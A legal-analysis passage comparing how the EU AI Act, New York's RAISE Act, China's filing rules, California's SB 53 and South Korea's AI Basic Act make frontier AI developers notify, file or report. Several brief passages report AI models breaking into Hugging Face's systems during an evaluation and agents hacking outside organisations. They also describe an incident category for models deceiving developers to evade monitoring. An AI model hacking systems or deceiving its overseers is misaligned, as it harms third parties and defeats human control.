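The line between the two kinds of designation is not always clear. A model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP that matches the best models has high-impact capabilities, so it meets Article 51(1)(a) by itself. The Commission could also find its capabilities "equivalent" and designate it under Article 52(4). Under Article 51(1)(a), the duties apply from when the model acquired those capabilities, while under Article 52(4) they start with the decision. The Commission's choice could therefore determine whether the provider has already missed months of duties. The provider would have good reason to argue that Article 52(4) is the proper route, since it could not have worked out its status from a compute figure.

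### A model that never posed a systemic risk

The Commission's reading is harder to defend when it ends up accepting the provider's arguments. Suppose a model passes 10^25 FLOP in March, the provider presents its arguments on time, and the Commission accepts them in September. Under the guidelines, the systemic-risk duties end only in September, so the provider owed them for six months for a model that the Commission now agrees never belonged in the class. Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision, so the period could be longer.

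When the Commission accepts a provider's arguments against classification, it treats the model as "no longer" belonging to the class, as if its decision had removed a status the model really had. If the status depends on facts, the provider can object that an acceptance should confirm that the model never belonged to the class, just as a rejection confirms that it belonged from the start.

How good the objection is depends on what the provider proved. The guidelines allow for two arguments:

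- The model lacks high-impact capabilities. In that case the provider has shown that the model never met the condition in Article 51(1)(a), and it is difficult to see where the duties came from. The Commission could answer that a presumption applies until someone rebuts it, and that providers would otherwise ignore the duties while they waited and gamble on winning.
- The model has high-impact capabilities but, because of its specific characteristics, does not present systemic risks. Here the model did meet the condition, and only the Commission's decision takes it out of the class. Release from the date of the decision fits this case much better.

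*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) goes further, with a reading that would also help the provider in the second case. On this reading, a model belongs to the class only if it has high-impact capabilities and also presents a systemic risk as Article 3(65) defines it. That definition requires a significant impact on the EU market, due to the model's reach or to actual or foreseeable harm that can spread at scale. A capable model without such a risk would never have been in the class. The wording of Article 51(1) weighs against this reading, since meeting any one of its conditions is enough, and the paper acknowledges that high-impact capabilities alone seem at first glance to suffice. However, the class is named after systemic risk, and it would be strange if the Act's definition of that term played no part in deciding which models belong.

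The Commission's position seems sound for the second argument and doubtful for the first. The problem may matter little in practice, because the Commission has little reason to pursue a provider whose model it has just removed from the class. A provider can also reduce the problem by notifying early. The Commission accepts forecast benchmark results as evidence, so a provider can make its argument before training starts. If the Commission accepts the argument before training compute passes 10^25 FLOP, the extra duties may never apply.

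### A model that never leaves the company

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, cites OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the incident. It is unclear whether a company that never intends to release such a model has to notify anyone of it, or owes any of the duties that the notification reports.

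The wording of the articles mostly favors the company. The Act applies to providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market, which means supplying them there for the first time in the course of a commercial activity. Its definition of these models excludes those "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". A company that places nothing on the market is not a provider of the model and has nothing to notify. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary on unreleased models, interprets the definitions this way and calls the result a structural gap, but it also finds real room for other interpretations.

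The opposing argument is more indirect. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), written for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, makes it in three steps. First, companies usually build a model into a system with tools and permissions rather than use it bare, especially if they want it to automate research. Second, under Article 3(11), a company puts a system into service when it supplies the system for its own use in the EU. Third, under Recital 97 of the Act's preamble, a model counts as placed on the market once its provider has built it into its own system and put that system into service. Using a model only inside the company could therefore count as placing it on the market.

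Pistillo adds that the opposite reading would distort the Act, which would then cover in-house systems built on weaker, specialised models but not those built on the most capable general-purpose models. He relies less on the simpler argument that "placing on the market" includes any use in a company's own business, because that would remove most of the difference between placing on the market and putting into service.

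Pistillo's main argument depends heavily on Recital 97. As he points out, the Court of Justice has held that a recital can cast light on a legal rule, but he also refuses to let a different recital widen the exemption for scientific research beyond its article. A company could make the same objection to his use of Recital 97. The recital's text is also mixed. It exempts a provider's own model when used in purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Under its next sentence, models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations", and the sentence after that excludes models used before release solely for research, development and prototyping.

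The Commission accepts that some internal use counts as placing a model on the market. *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, a commentary by the law firm Bird & Bird, says the guidelines' examples include a model that a company uses only in-house, if that use is essential to a product or service it offers to others or affects people's rights in the EU. A model that writes much of the code for a commercial chatbot might well qualify. The case is weaker for a model that only runs experiments, though a company could find it difficult to distinguish the two uses if the experiments lead to its next product.

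Two further limits matter for American developers. The first is geographical, since putting into service for one's own use means use in the EU. Article 2(1)(c) also covers systems outside the EU whose output people use inside it, and Pistillo gives the example of a foreign developer sharing its system's research results with staff in Europe. But this provision concerns systems, and meeting it does not seem nearly enough to show that the company has placed the underlying model on the EU market.

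The second limit is that Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. Apollo Research takes this to mean the time before any deployment, internal or external. A model that escapes during a test, before the company has put it to use, would then be outside the Act even on Pistillo's broad reading. The Hugging Face case could therefore depend on whether OpenAI was already using the research model for its own work, which has little to do with the harm.

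Commission officials have spoken as if the Act is adequate. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in October that its rules cover the lifecycle of models, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), a news report on enforcement. But Pistillo separates the duties a provider owes before releasing a model the Act covers from the question of whether the Act covers a purely internal model at all, and Virkkunen's statement addresses only those duties. A few days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, and that it was uncertain whether the Act covers models that escape from testing.

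Both companies had told the Commission about their incidents before making them public. But *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*, a Financial Express article relaying a Reuters report, describes these briefings as voluntary, so they don't show that either company accepted a legal duty.

The problem also complicates the duty to notify before training. No model is on the market yet, so on a strict reading of the definition the provider would have nothing to notify. The best way to reconcile the provisions is probably to make the duty depend on the developer's plans. A developer that intends to release the model would notify before training, while one training only for its own research would not have to notify unless its plans changed, and the two weeks would run from that change. Article 52 contains no such rule, though, and a developer could abuse one by describing every large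 run as research until just before release.

Designation would not solve the problem either, because both powers in Article 52 apply to a "general-purpose AI model". If the definition excludes an internal model, the Commission cannot designate it.

### Amendments and disputes so far

The 2026 amendments to the AI Act, known as the Digital Omnibus, did not change this procedure. The European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 marks the passages that the Omnibus added or amended, and Article 52 has no such marks. Article 51 also seems unchanged. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which sets out the text Parliament adopted in June, describes the changes as targeted, and its opening recitals deal with matters such as AI literacy and intimate images.

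No dispute over a notification appears to have become public. The Commission's first formal enforcement step was to request information from providers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, the day Virkkunen confirmed them, according to Huxiu. Mondaq describes one set about safety, security and monitoring, and another, sent to more than 30 companies, about copyright and summaries of training data, but neither was about classification.

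There may have been disagreements that were never made public. The AI Office, the European Commission department that supervises these models, prefers to begin with what the Commission calls technical compliance dialogues, and uses its formal powers if those are not enough. A provider and the AI Office could settle a model's status in these dialogues without a published decision.

A provider that wants a ruling needs a decision to challenge, and an undisputed notification does not lead to one. The first judgment on when the duties begin is therefore more likely to involve a provider that contested its status or never notified. If that provider had not released its model, the court may have to decide whether the Act applies to the model before deciding when the duties began.

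## Filing as a condition of operating: New York and China

A provider that fails to notify the European Commission breaks a duty, but Article 52 does not forbid it to train or sell the model in the meantime. New York's rule is stricter. From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. However, nobody has to approve the statement, and the statute requires it to cover the company, not the model.

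China's system is nearly the reverse of New York's. Officials review generative AI services before publishing a filing number, but the main filing clauses do not expressly ban a service whose provider has not filed. Chinese legal scholars disagree about what kind of official act a filing is, and some filings have come to work like licences.

### The ban in Section 1428

The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), which gives the official text, opens with the ban on developing, deploying or operating a frontier model without filing. Only "deploy" is defined. In the bill that the New York State Legislature passed, it means letting an outsider use, modify or copy a frontier model or combine it with other software, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. In their ordinary meaning, developing and operating include training a model and running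 it inside the company, so a large developer probably can't avoid filing by keeping its model unreleased. The argument that an unreleased model is exempt has a much better chance in the EU.

The ban also applies to activity "in whole or in part in New York state", so a research team in Manhattan might be enough to trigger the ban even if all the chips are in Texas. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the Act as applying to developers that make their models available in New York. That is narrower than the text, which a cautious developer would follow. The ban begins with the words "Except as otherwise provided in this section", but Section 1428 provides no exceptions. The Act's exceptions are in Section 1426, for academic research at accredited New York universities and for the state's Empire AI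 consortium.

Davis Wright Tremaine reads the section as requiring a statement before the developer starts developing a frontier model, which in practice means before training. The law firm's reading is safer and probably correct, although a developer could object that a frontier model is defined as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so nobody can be developing one until the total passes that figure. But a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it has begun training and intends to use that much compute, and a ban on developing would achieve little if it started when the model was nearly finished.

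If its revenue is high enough, the developer in the earlier example needs a statement on file once it intends to pass the threshold. Pre-training at 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP requires no statement if the developer plans no further training. If it then decides to add enough reinforcement learning to bring the total to 1.06 × 10^26 FLOP, it must have a statement on file before it continues.

A company can also come under the ban without doing anything new. The revenue test is based on the preceding calendar year, so a frontier developer whose group revenue passes $500 million during 2027 becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2028. Because the section has no grace period, a company whose model is already running in New York has to file before the end of 2027, possibly before it knows its final revenue for the year.

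To operate lawfully, a developer must pay "the required share" as well as file. The Department of Financial Services (DFS) divides the cost of administering the Act among large frontier developers in "pro rata shares", but the section does not specify what the shares are proportional to. If the cost were $10 million a year and five developers were liable, equal shares would be $2 million each, whereas with shares based on revenue the biggest company would pay most of the total. The payment condition presumably applies only once DFS has sent a bill and payment is due, since nobody can pay an unknown amount. After that, a developer that has filed but not paid seems to be operating as unlawfully as one that never filed.

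### What the statement contains

Under subdivision 3, a disclosure statement has to include:

- the developer's identity and every name under which it does business
- the address of its principal place of business and of each office in New York
- its significant owners
- names and details for a main contact, a secondary contact and a tertiary contact

A private developer lists in its statement everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more of it, or did in the previous five years. A beneficial owner is someone who enjoys the benefit of the shares, even if they are held in another name. If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, the threshold is 50%. A private developer could therefore have up to twenty current owners to name, while a publicly traded one with widely held shares may have none. A private developer that went public could leave most of its investors out of its next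 statement.

The main contact is responsible for receiving inquiries from DIGIT, the DFS office that administers the Act, and from other government bodies. The section doesn't make this person an agent who accepts legal papers from private claimants, so it lacks one of the main benefits of an ordinary company register.

The list doesn't include a developer's models, their training compute or any safety information. A developer with six frontier models would file the same statement as a developer with one. Since training compute determines who has to file, DIGIT can't use the listed details to check whether a company has classified itself correctly. For information about models, the state has to rely on other documents, such as the transparency report that a developer publishes when it releases a model.

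However, subdivision 2 requires the statement to contain "all the information required by the office", so DIGIT could add a question about models or compute to its form. A developer that refused to answer such a question would have to argue that subdivision 3 is a complete list, and the wording of subdivision 2 makes that argument difficult. Section 1429 also lets DIGIT consider additional reporting requirements to promote safety and transparency. The drafters may have expected the form to cover models, because a developer must renew its statement when "ownership of the frontier model" is transferred, even though the statement never mentions the model.

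### When a statement stops being current

Section 1428 does not define "current", but most of the term's meaning can be inferred from the renewal rule in subdivision 2. A developer must renew its statement every two years, or sooner if the frontier model changes owner or the reported information changes materially. A statement therefore stops being current after two years, or earlier if either change occurs.

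The two-year limit is fairly easy to apply. A developer that files on 1 December 2026 should renew by 1 December 2028. It could argue that the two years run from 1 January 2027, when the section takes effect, but it would gain only a month, during which it might be operating unlawfully.

Material changes are harder, because the section doesn't give the developer any time to report them. Suppose a new investor buys 6% of a private developer. Read strictly, the section would require the developer to stop operating its models in New York until it had filed again. The developer could reply that the filing must list owners "at the time of the filing", so the old list is still accurate for that date. But on that reading, the duty to report material changes would almost never apply to changes in ownership. A court might instead allow a reasonable time for renewal, though the text has no such rule.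 The word "material" should at least exclude trivial changes, such as a new telephone number for the tertiary contact.

Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026) reports that any change of ownership requires a renewal. The law's text refers more specifically to ownership of the model. An investor who buys 6% of the company does not acquire the model, so the purchase requires a renewal only if it is a material change to the list of owners.

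Selling a model may leave nobody subject to the ban. Suppose a developer sells its only frontier model to a large retailer, which runs it in New York without further training. The seller no longer operates a frontier model. The retailer does, but it hasn't trained one, and Davis Wright Tremaine notes that companies that only use, deploy or host other developers' models are not frontier developers. The ban covers only large frontier developers, so it doesn't seem to apply to the retailer. The attorney general could cite the penalty clause, which refers to "any person", but that clause also concerns a filing "as required by this section".

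### Whether New York has created a licence

Section 1428 sets no standard of safety or competence for developers. It contains no procedure for approving or refusing a statement and no power to suspend or revoke one. Under this section alone, a developer may operate once it has filed and paid, and not before, regardless of how dangerous its model is.

Section 1428 has no wording that requires official approval, and other parts of the Act suggest that the legislature left it out on purpose. A large developer needs the office's agreement to change the quarterly schedule for its summaries of internal risk assessments. The law firm Davis Polk also mentions the office's power to approve federal laws or guidance as alternative standards for incident reporting.

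The ban still gives the filing some of the force of a licence. A bank lending to a developer would want proof of a current statement, much as it would want to see a factory's permits. The main difference is that a developer whose statement has lapsed can resume lawful operation on its own, by filing a proper one and paying what it owes, whereas a doctor who has lost a licence has to persuade an authority to restore it.

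DIGIT could make the filing more like a licence through its control of the form. If it rejected a statement as incomplete, the ban would apply to the developer again. That would be a refusal on formal grounds, which the developer could normally fix by supplying the missing information. But if DIGIT kept asking for more, the effect could be close to a discretionary refusal.

Rulemaking could make the filing requirement more like a licence. Davis Wright Tremaine stresses that DFS may adopt rules "as needed", a broader power than California gave its agency. If a DFS rule said that a statement took effect only after DIGIT had approved the developer's safety framework, the filing would in effect be a licence. Developers would have a good argument that a power to implement the Act does not allow DFS to add an approval requirement that the legislature left out. DFS could answer that the Act lets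 it prescribe how developers file, but approving a safety framework goes well beyond that. No court has decided how far the power extends.

Governor Kathy Hochul may want stronger controls. Infobae reports that the state is considering "kill switches", emergency mechanisms to isolate or shut down an advanced model that is out of control. Section 1428 does not give DIGIT the power to do this, so the state would presumably need a new law.

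### The start date and the department's instructions

Press reports in September 2026 were unclear about when registration would become compulsory. Infobae described two stages, with compulsory registration in November and the remaining duties in January. *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, a report by the local radio station WRFA, also gave November. But elsewhere both reports gave 1 January 2027 as the start of the duty to file statements.

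The statute gives only the January date. Section 1428 takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the amendments Hochul signed in March replaced a clause that would have brought the Act into effect ninety days after it became law. The November date is only when DIGIT opened its portal. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) gives 1 January as the registration deadline, and the National Law Review reports that DFS has told developers to register by that date.

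A developer that runs a frontier model in New York in December 2026 without a statement on file is not breaking Section 1428. The ban begins at the start of 1 January 2027, so the developer's statement needs to be on file by then. A statement filed through the portal in November or December should count, since the section requires only that a current statement be on file.

Developers know less about the details of what DFS will require. According to the National Law Review, they must set up access to the portal, confirm that the person filing has authority to act for the company, and submit the required information. It also cites DFS guidance that makes the quarterly risk summaries due thirty days after each quarter ends. It mentions no formal regulation on disclosure statements and no question on the form about models or compute. DIGIT is still very new. WRFA reported in September that Marc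 Gilman, the deputy director for the RAISE Act, was DIGIT's first full-time hire.

The lack of a regulation probably matters less here than for other duties, because Section 1428 itself requires developers to use whatever form the office prescribes. A federal challenge could matter more, and Davis Wright Tremaine considers the Act a possible target of President Trump's executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they regard as too burdensome. The January date stands unless a court or Congress intervenes.

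### China's filing procedures

The Chinese term for administrative filing, *bei'an* (备案), covers many kinds of procedures. In *行政备案的实践类型与法治化路径*, a study of administrative filing in general, Wang Youhai (2023) counts about 110 laws and 270 administrative regulations that contain filing rules, and complains that both the concept and the practice lack clear standards.

The city of Guangzhou's guide for companies, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, distinguishes algorithm filing, large-model filing and registration. Algorithm filing comes from rules on recommendation algorithms that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) issued with three other national bodies. Article 24 of those rules allows a provider to launch its service before filing, but it must file within ten working days of the launch. The provider submits its name, the form and field of the service, the type of algorithm, its own assessment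 of the algorithm, and the information it proposes to make public.

Large-model filing covers generative AI services, such as chatbots, and is based on the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. Seven national bodies issued the Measures in July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August, as the law firm Han Kun explains in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (2023). If a service can influence public opinion or mobilise people, Article 17 requires the provider to carry out a security assessment, complete algorithm filing under the earlier rules, and file changes and cancellations.

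Article 17 refers back to the algorithm rules, under which a provider can file after launch, and does not create a separate filing for large models. Guangzhou's guide, however, describes large-model filing as a filing for going online. The provincial CAC office sends the material to the national CAC, which publishes a number once the service has "passed". The review before launch therefore seems to come more from the security assessment and official practice than from the wording on filing.

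In China, registration is for companies that build on someone else's model. A provider registers its app if the app offers a public service of the same influential kind and calls a model that has already completed large-model filing, whether through an API (a software connection to the model) or in another direct way. The term is confusing because people in New York use "registration" for the developer's main filing.

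None of these procedures depends on training compute. The law firm Guantao explains in *企业如何正确认识算法备案?* that the official definition of services with public influence includes forums, blogs, chat groups, short videos, livestreams, mini-programs and any other service that lets the public express opinions or can mobilise people to act. Guantao finds that the authorities interpret this definition broadly and advises companies to assume that almost any information service for the public may qualify.

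Two hypothetical companies show how China's trigger differs from New York's. The first trains a model in New York with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, has $1 billion in revenue and lets only its own researchers use the model. It needs a disclosure statement in New York, but China's filing rules would not cover it because they depend on offering a service to the public. The second runs a popular chatbot on a small model trained with 10^22 FLOP. It would probably have to file in China, but it falls below New York's compute threshold, which is ten thousand times higher.

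### Whether Chinese filing is a disguised licence

Chinese agencies have relied more on filing as the government has tried to cut back approvals and simplify regulation. Wang warns that they may keep exercising approval powers under the name of filing. He lists "filing-style licences", excessive filing requirements and poorly supervised filing systems among the practices that harm businesses.

Under China's Administrative Licensing Law, ministries can't create a licensing requirement through their own rules. Ministries and similar national bodies issued the algorithm rules and the Interim Measures, so the legal basis for filing under them is doubtful if filing is in substance a licence, and much stronger if it is only a way of collecting information.

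Wang distinguishes preventive filings, filings that notify an authority, and filings after the event, based on when they take place and how officials review them. Going by those labels, large-model filing looks preventive, while algorithm filing under Article 24 looks more like notification or filing after the event. He argues that a filing should impose a positive duty to supply information but not prohibit the activity itself. By that standard, a provider that launched without filing would breach the duty to file, but the service would not be unlawful for that reason alone.

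A ban on launching a service until officials approve it would go beyond what Wang thinks a filing should do, and so would New York's ban. But his standard can't be used to decide whether either system is a licence, because it considers only whether the law prohibits the activity, not whether an official can refuse. New York's statute and China's large-model filing differ greatly on whether an official can refuse.

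Scholars also disagree about what the authority does when it accepts a filing. Liu Tianlong (2025) argues in *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善* that algorithm filing should count as a factual act, which in Chinese administrative law roughly means something officials do without intending to change anyone's legal position, such as archiving a document. Wang rejects this classification for administrative filing in general. He considers filing an administrative act that does not yet have a settled legal form, and wants it to have proper procedures and rules on liability.

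Liu's view fits a filing that only records what a provider has submitted. It fits much less well if officials can withhold a filing number and the provider can't launch without one, because withholding the number affects the provider's position. Wang's view therefore seems better suited to large-model filing, whatever the right answer is for ordinary algorithm filing. The classification could matter in court, since a provider would usually find it easier to challenge an administrative act than a factual one.

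*生成式人工智能算法备案的现状检视与路向探索* (2025), a study of filing for generative AI, focuses more on procedure. It finds that authorities do not fully carry out their filing duties and proposes that the law confirm their duty to receive the material and review it procedurally. Under its proposal, officials would also have to tell providers what to correct and would need clearer standards for different kinds of review. These rules would limit hidden discretion because providers could see whether the authority was asking for a missing document or objecting to the service itself.

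A private company that controls distribution can make a filing or permit necessary in practice, even if its legal status is uncertain. On 31 July 2023, two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect, a leading app store announced that it was removing nearly 100 apps connected with ChatGPT. In the explanation Han Kun quotes, the store told developers that they lacked the licence they needed to operate in China and referred to permits from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Because the store named that ministry rather than the CAC, the case does not show that CAC filing is a licence.

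### Refusals and lapses in the two systems

| | New York disclosure statement | Chinese algorithm filing | Chinese large-model filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Training compute above 10^26 operations and group revenue above $500 million | Public service that can influence opinion or mobilise people | Generative AI service with the same public influence |
| Timing | Before developing, deploying or operating | Within ten working days of launch | Apparently before launch |
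| Main contents | Company, owners and contacts | Service, type of algorithm and self-assessment | Security assessment and filing material |
| Official discretion | No power to approve or refuse in the text | Scope of review disputed | Provincial and national officials decide whether the service passes |
| Expiry | After two years, or earlier after certain changes | No fixed term in Article 24's filing duty; the provider files changes | No fixed term in Article 17; the provider files changes |

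New York's statute has no procedure for refusing a statement, so a dispute would probably be about whether a developer had really filed one. If DIGIT claimed an answer was missing, the developer could supply it or argue that the office had no right to ask for it. In China, the review covers the security of the service, so a provider whose service does not pass may have to change the service itself.

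A refusal in China can also affect companies that have filed nothing themselves. An app developer can register a service only if it calls a model that has already completed large-model filing. If the model's provider never passes, the app developer may have to switch to another model or seek a full filing of its own. In New York, by contrast, a business customer does not need its own disclosure statement to use a frontier model, and Section 1428 does not make that use unlawful when the model developer's statement lapses.

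However, a lapse seems to leave a developer worse off in New York than it would under the Chinese clauses. In New York, the developer's right to operate depends on a document that can expire even if the model has not changed. Articles 17 and 24 require a Chinese provider to keep its filing up to date, but they do not make the filing number expire after two years. The 2025 study recommends more flexible filing periods, which could bring Chinese practice closer to New York's system of renewal.

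## Filing that only informs the regulator: California, South Korea and the former US federal rule

Under the California, South Korean and former US federal rules, developers file to inform officials, and their right to operate doesn't depend on the filing. A company that misses a report in California or South Korea breaks the law, but it can carry on training and selling the model unless someone takes further action against it. The former federal rule worked in much the same way. In New York, by contrast, a large developer that lets its disclosure statement lapse has to stop work on its frontier models there until it files again.

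### What California developers publish

California's SB 53 relies at least as much on publication as on filing. The enacted law, the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), requires a large frontier developer to publish a frontier AI framework on its website. The framework describes how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does about such risks, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it secures unreleased model weights. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must be of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control.

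The second public document is a transparency report. Every frontier developer, including those below the $500 million revenue threshold, must publish one by the day it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report gives the developer's website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and the results, and explain how far outside evaluators took part. A developer may include all this in a system card, the technical document that many companies already publish with a new model.

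A large developer's framework affects its duties more than anything it files with the state, because SB 53 requires the developer to comply with its own framework. For example, the law doesn't require outside testing, but a company that promises it in its framework for every release must carry it out. The company can later drop the promise. It has 30 days to publish and justify a material change, so it could apparently release a model under the revised framework before publishing the revision. Readers might still notice, because the transparency report for that model would have to state how far outsiders were involved.

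### What goes to the Office of Emergency Services

California's disaster agency, the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), receives the documents not meant for the public. Its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page links to a portal for summaries of risk from internal use and reports of critical safety incidents.

| Document | Who owes it | Where it goes | Deadline |
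|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | Company website | Yearly review; material changes within 30 days |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | Company website | Before or at deployment |
| Summary of risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
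| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery |
| Disclosure of imminent danger to life or of serious injury | All frontier developers | An appropriate authority, such as the police | Within 24 hours of discovery |

The summaries cover catastrophic risks from a developer's internal use of its models, whether or not it ever releases them. A developer can replace the three-month schedule with its own by telling the office in writing. The new schedule must be reasonable but, unlike in New York, the office doesn't have to agree to it.

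The law defines "critical safety incident" narrowly. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised and a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. Theft of model weights counts only if someone dies or is hurt, so a developer that discovers a foreign intelligence service has copied its best model might have nothing to report. The fourth kind of incident, which requires no injury, occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

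SB 53's whistleblower provisions use a wider definition, which also covers theft of weights that leads to property damage. BSA (2026), a software trade group, uses this definition when comparing California's incident reporting with South Korea's, but the duty to report uses the narrower one.

The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models shows how much SB 53's reporting requirement can leave out. No injuries have been reported, and the damage seems to have been far below $1 billion. OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-in under SB 53 only if the models had deceived OpenAI in the way the fourth definition describes. Whether that definition applies is debatable, because the models were in an evaluation, though perhaps not one designed to elicit deception.

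### What the office may do with the reports

The office must review incident reports from developers and may review those from the public. It may also pass developers' incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after strongly considering any risk to trade secrets or security. The clause that allows this doesn't mention the summaries of internal risk, which only staff with a specific need to know may see. The reports and the summaries are both exempt from California's public records law. From 1 January 2027 the office must produce an annual report with anonymised and combined information about the incidents it has reviewed.

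SB 53 does not give the office power to stop a model, inspect a company or demand the full assessment behind a summary. If a summary is alarming, the office may have to rely on persuasion or on powers in other laws. Only the attorney general can sue for a civil penalty under SB 53. The office will certainly be well informed about some companies, but the law gives it little power to act on the information. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, a forum commentary, therefore overstates the office's role when it says the law suddenly makes the office an important governing body for frontier AI.

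One declaration to the office does have a legal effect. The office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard. To the extent that it does, California treats it as complying with the state's incident-reporting rules, but if it breaks the federal standard, it violates SB 53. A federal guidance document could therefore bind a company in California even if it is not binding under federal law. The arrangement lasts until the developer withdraws its declaration or the office revokes the designation.

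### California has no register

SB 53 does not create a register of frontier models or their developers. Its duties apply to companies that pass a training threshold of 10^26 operations, but it does not require them to tell the state that they have passed it or to include a model's training compute in the transparency report.

Suppose a startup with $100 million in revenue trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and uses it only for its own research. The startup is a frontier developer but not a large one, so it needs no framework and no summaries of internal risk. It doesn't have to publish a transparency report because it hasn't deployed the model. Unless it has a critical safety incident, it has nothing to publish or file, and the state may never learn that the model exists.

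California would find it easier to notice a large developer, because the developer's framework should be on its website. But if a company's website has no framework, officials can't tell from that alone whether the company is breaking the law or is below the threshold. New York can start from a list of companies that have identified themselves. California's legislature seems to have recognized the difficulty, since it told the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year from 2027 and to consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

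### South Korea's submissions

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Jie (2026), in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, reports that officials called the Act's safety duties for the most advanced systems a world first. But the EU's duties for models with systemic risk had already applied for more than five months.

The Act leaves the compute threshold to an enforcement decree, which the government can change without returning to parliament. The threshold was 10^26 FLOP in August 2026, when BSA wrote to the ministry. According to BSA, Article 32 also requires that the AI use the most advanced technology and pose a risk of widespread and significant impact on life, physical safety and fundamental rights. A developer above 10^26 FLOP can therefore argue that its model is dated or does not pose such a risk, but this argument would not help it in California.

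If an AI meets all three conditions, its operator must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the AI's lifecycle and set up a system to manage safety incidents. The operator then submits the results to the Minister of Science and ICT, as the law firm Shin & Kim also notes in its summary of Article 32. This account of what the company has done about risk is closer to California's summaries than to New York's list of owners. The submission doesn't seem to be a request for approval, and none of the Act's article headings listed by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) refers to a licence or a register of models.

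A large enough AI business with no address or office in South Korea must also appoint a domestic representative and report the appointment in writing, according to IAPP's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*. International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, lists three thresholds, any one of which is enough: total revenue of 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year, AI service revenue of 10 billion won, or an average of one million daily users in the country. None of them depends on training compute, so the provider of a popular chatbot built on a small model could have to appoint a representative without having to make a safety submission.

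The ministry has also drafted a notice on how operators should carry out their safety duties. The draft that BSA commented on in August 2026 would require operators to report a safety incident within 24 hours of becoming aware of it, send a second report within 7 days, and explain the cause and the remedy within 15 days. BSA asked the ministry to defer the notice until a working group had finished reviewing the Act. The group is expected to consider, among other things, whether cumulative compute is still a suitable criterion.

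The draft would also count all training-related computation, even data pre-processing, but let an operator exclude computation that made "no substantial contribution" to the AI's capabilities. BSA objects that nobody has defined the phrase. The model in the earlier example reached 1.06 × 10^26 FLOP after reinforcement learning. If its developer discarded most of the answers the model produced, the developer could say that the computation behind them made no substantial contribution and report a total below the threshold. The European Commission, by contrast, counts discarded samples.

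The Korean draft is clearer than New York's statute about who has duties when one company pre-trains a model and another trains it past 10^26 FLOP. In New York, neither company may count as a frontier developer. Under the Korean draft, the second company would take on all the duties if its change was a "substantial modification" and the AI met the other two conditions. BSA objects that the second company would have to assess risks from earlier training it never saw, while the original developer would have no duties. The objection is fair, and BSA's proposal to make the second company responsible only for the risks of its own changes would partly address it, but nobody would then have to report on the original training.

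### South Korea's grace period

The ministry is generally holding off on investigations and fines for at least a year, so the grace period should last until at least 22 January 2027. The International Trade Administration mentions exceptions for serious social harm, such as loss of life or human-rights violations, and Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content* adds harm to the nation. The Act's duties already apply, so an operator that submits nothing in 2026 is breaking Article 32, even though the ministry has said it will usually not act.

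Even after the grace period, a missing safety submission may not lead directly to a fine. IAPP's account of the sanctions mentions failing to tell users they are dealing with AI, failing to appoint a domestic representative, and disobeying an order from the ministry. By that account, the ministry would first have to order the operator to comply and could fine it only if it refused. The right to operate in South Korea does not depend on making a submission, but a company that persistently refuses to make one might eventually face an order to suspend its service.

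### The federal reporting duty, 2023 to 2025

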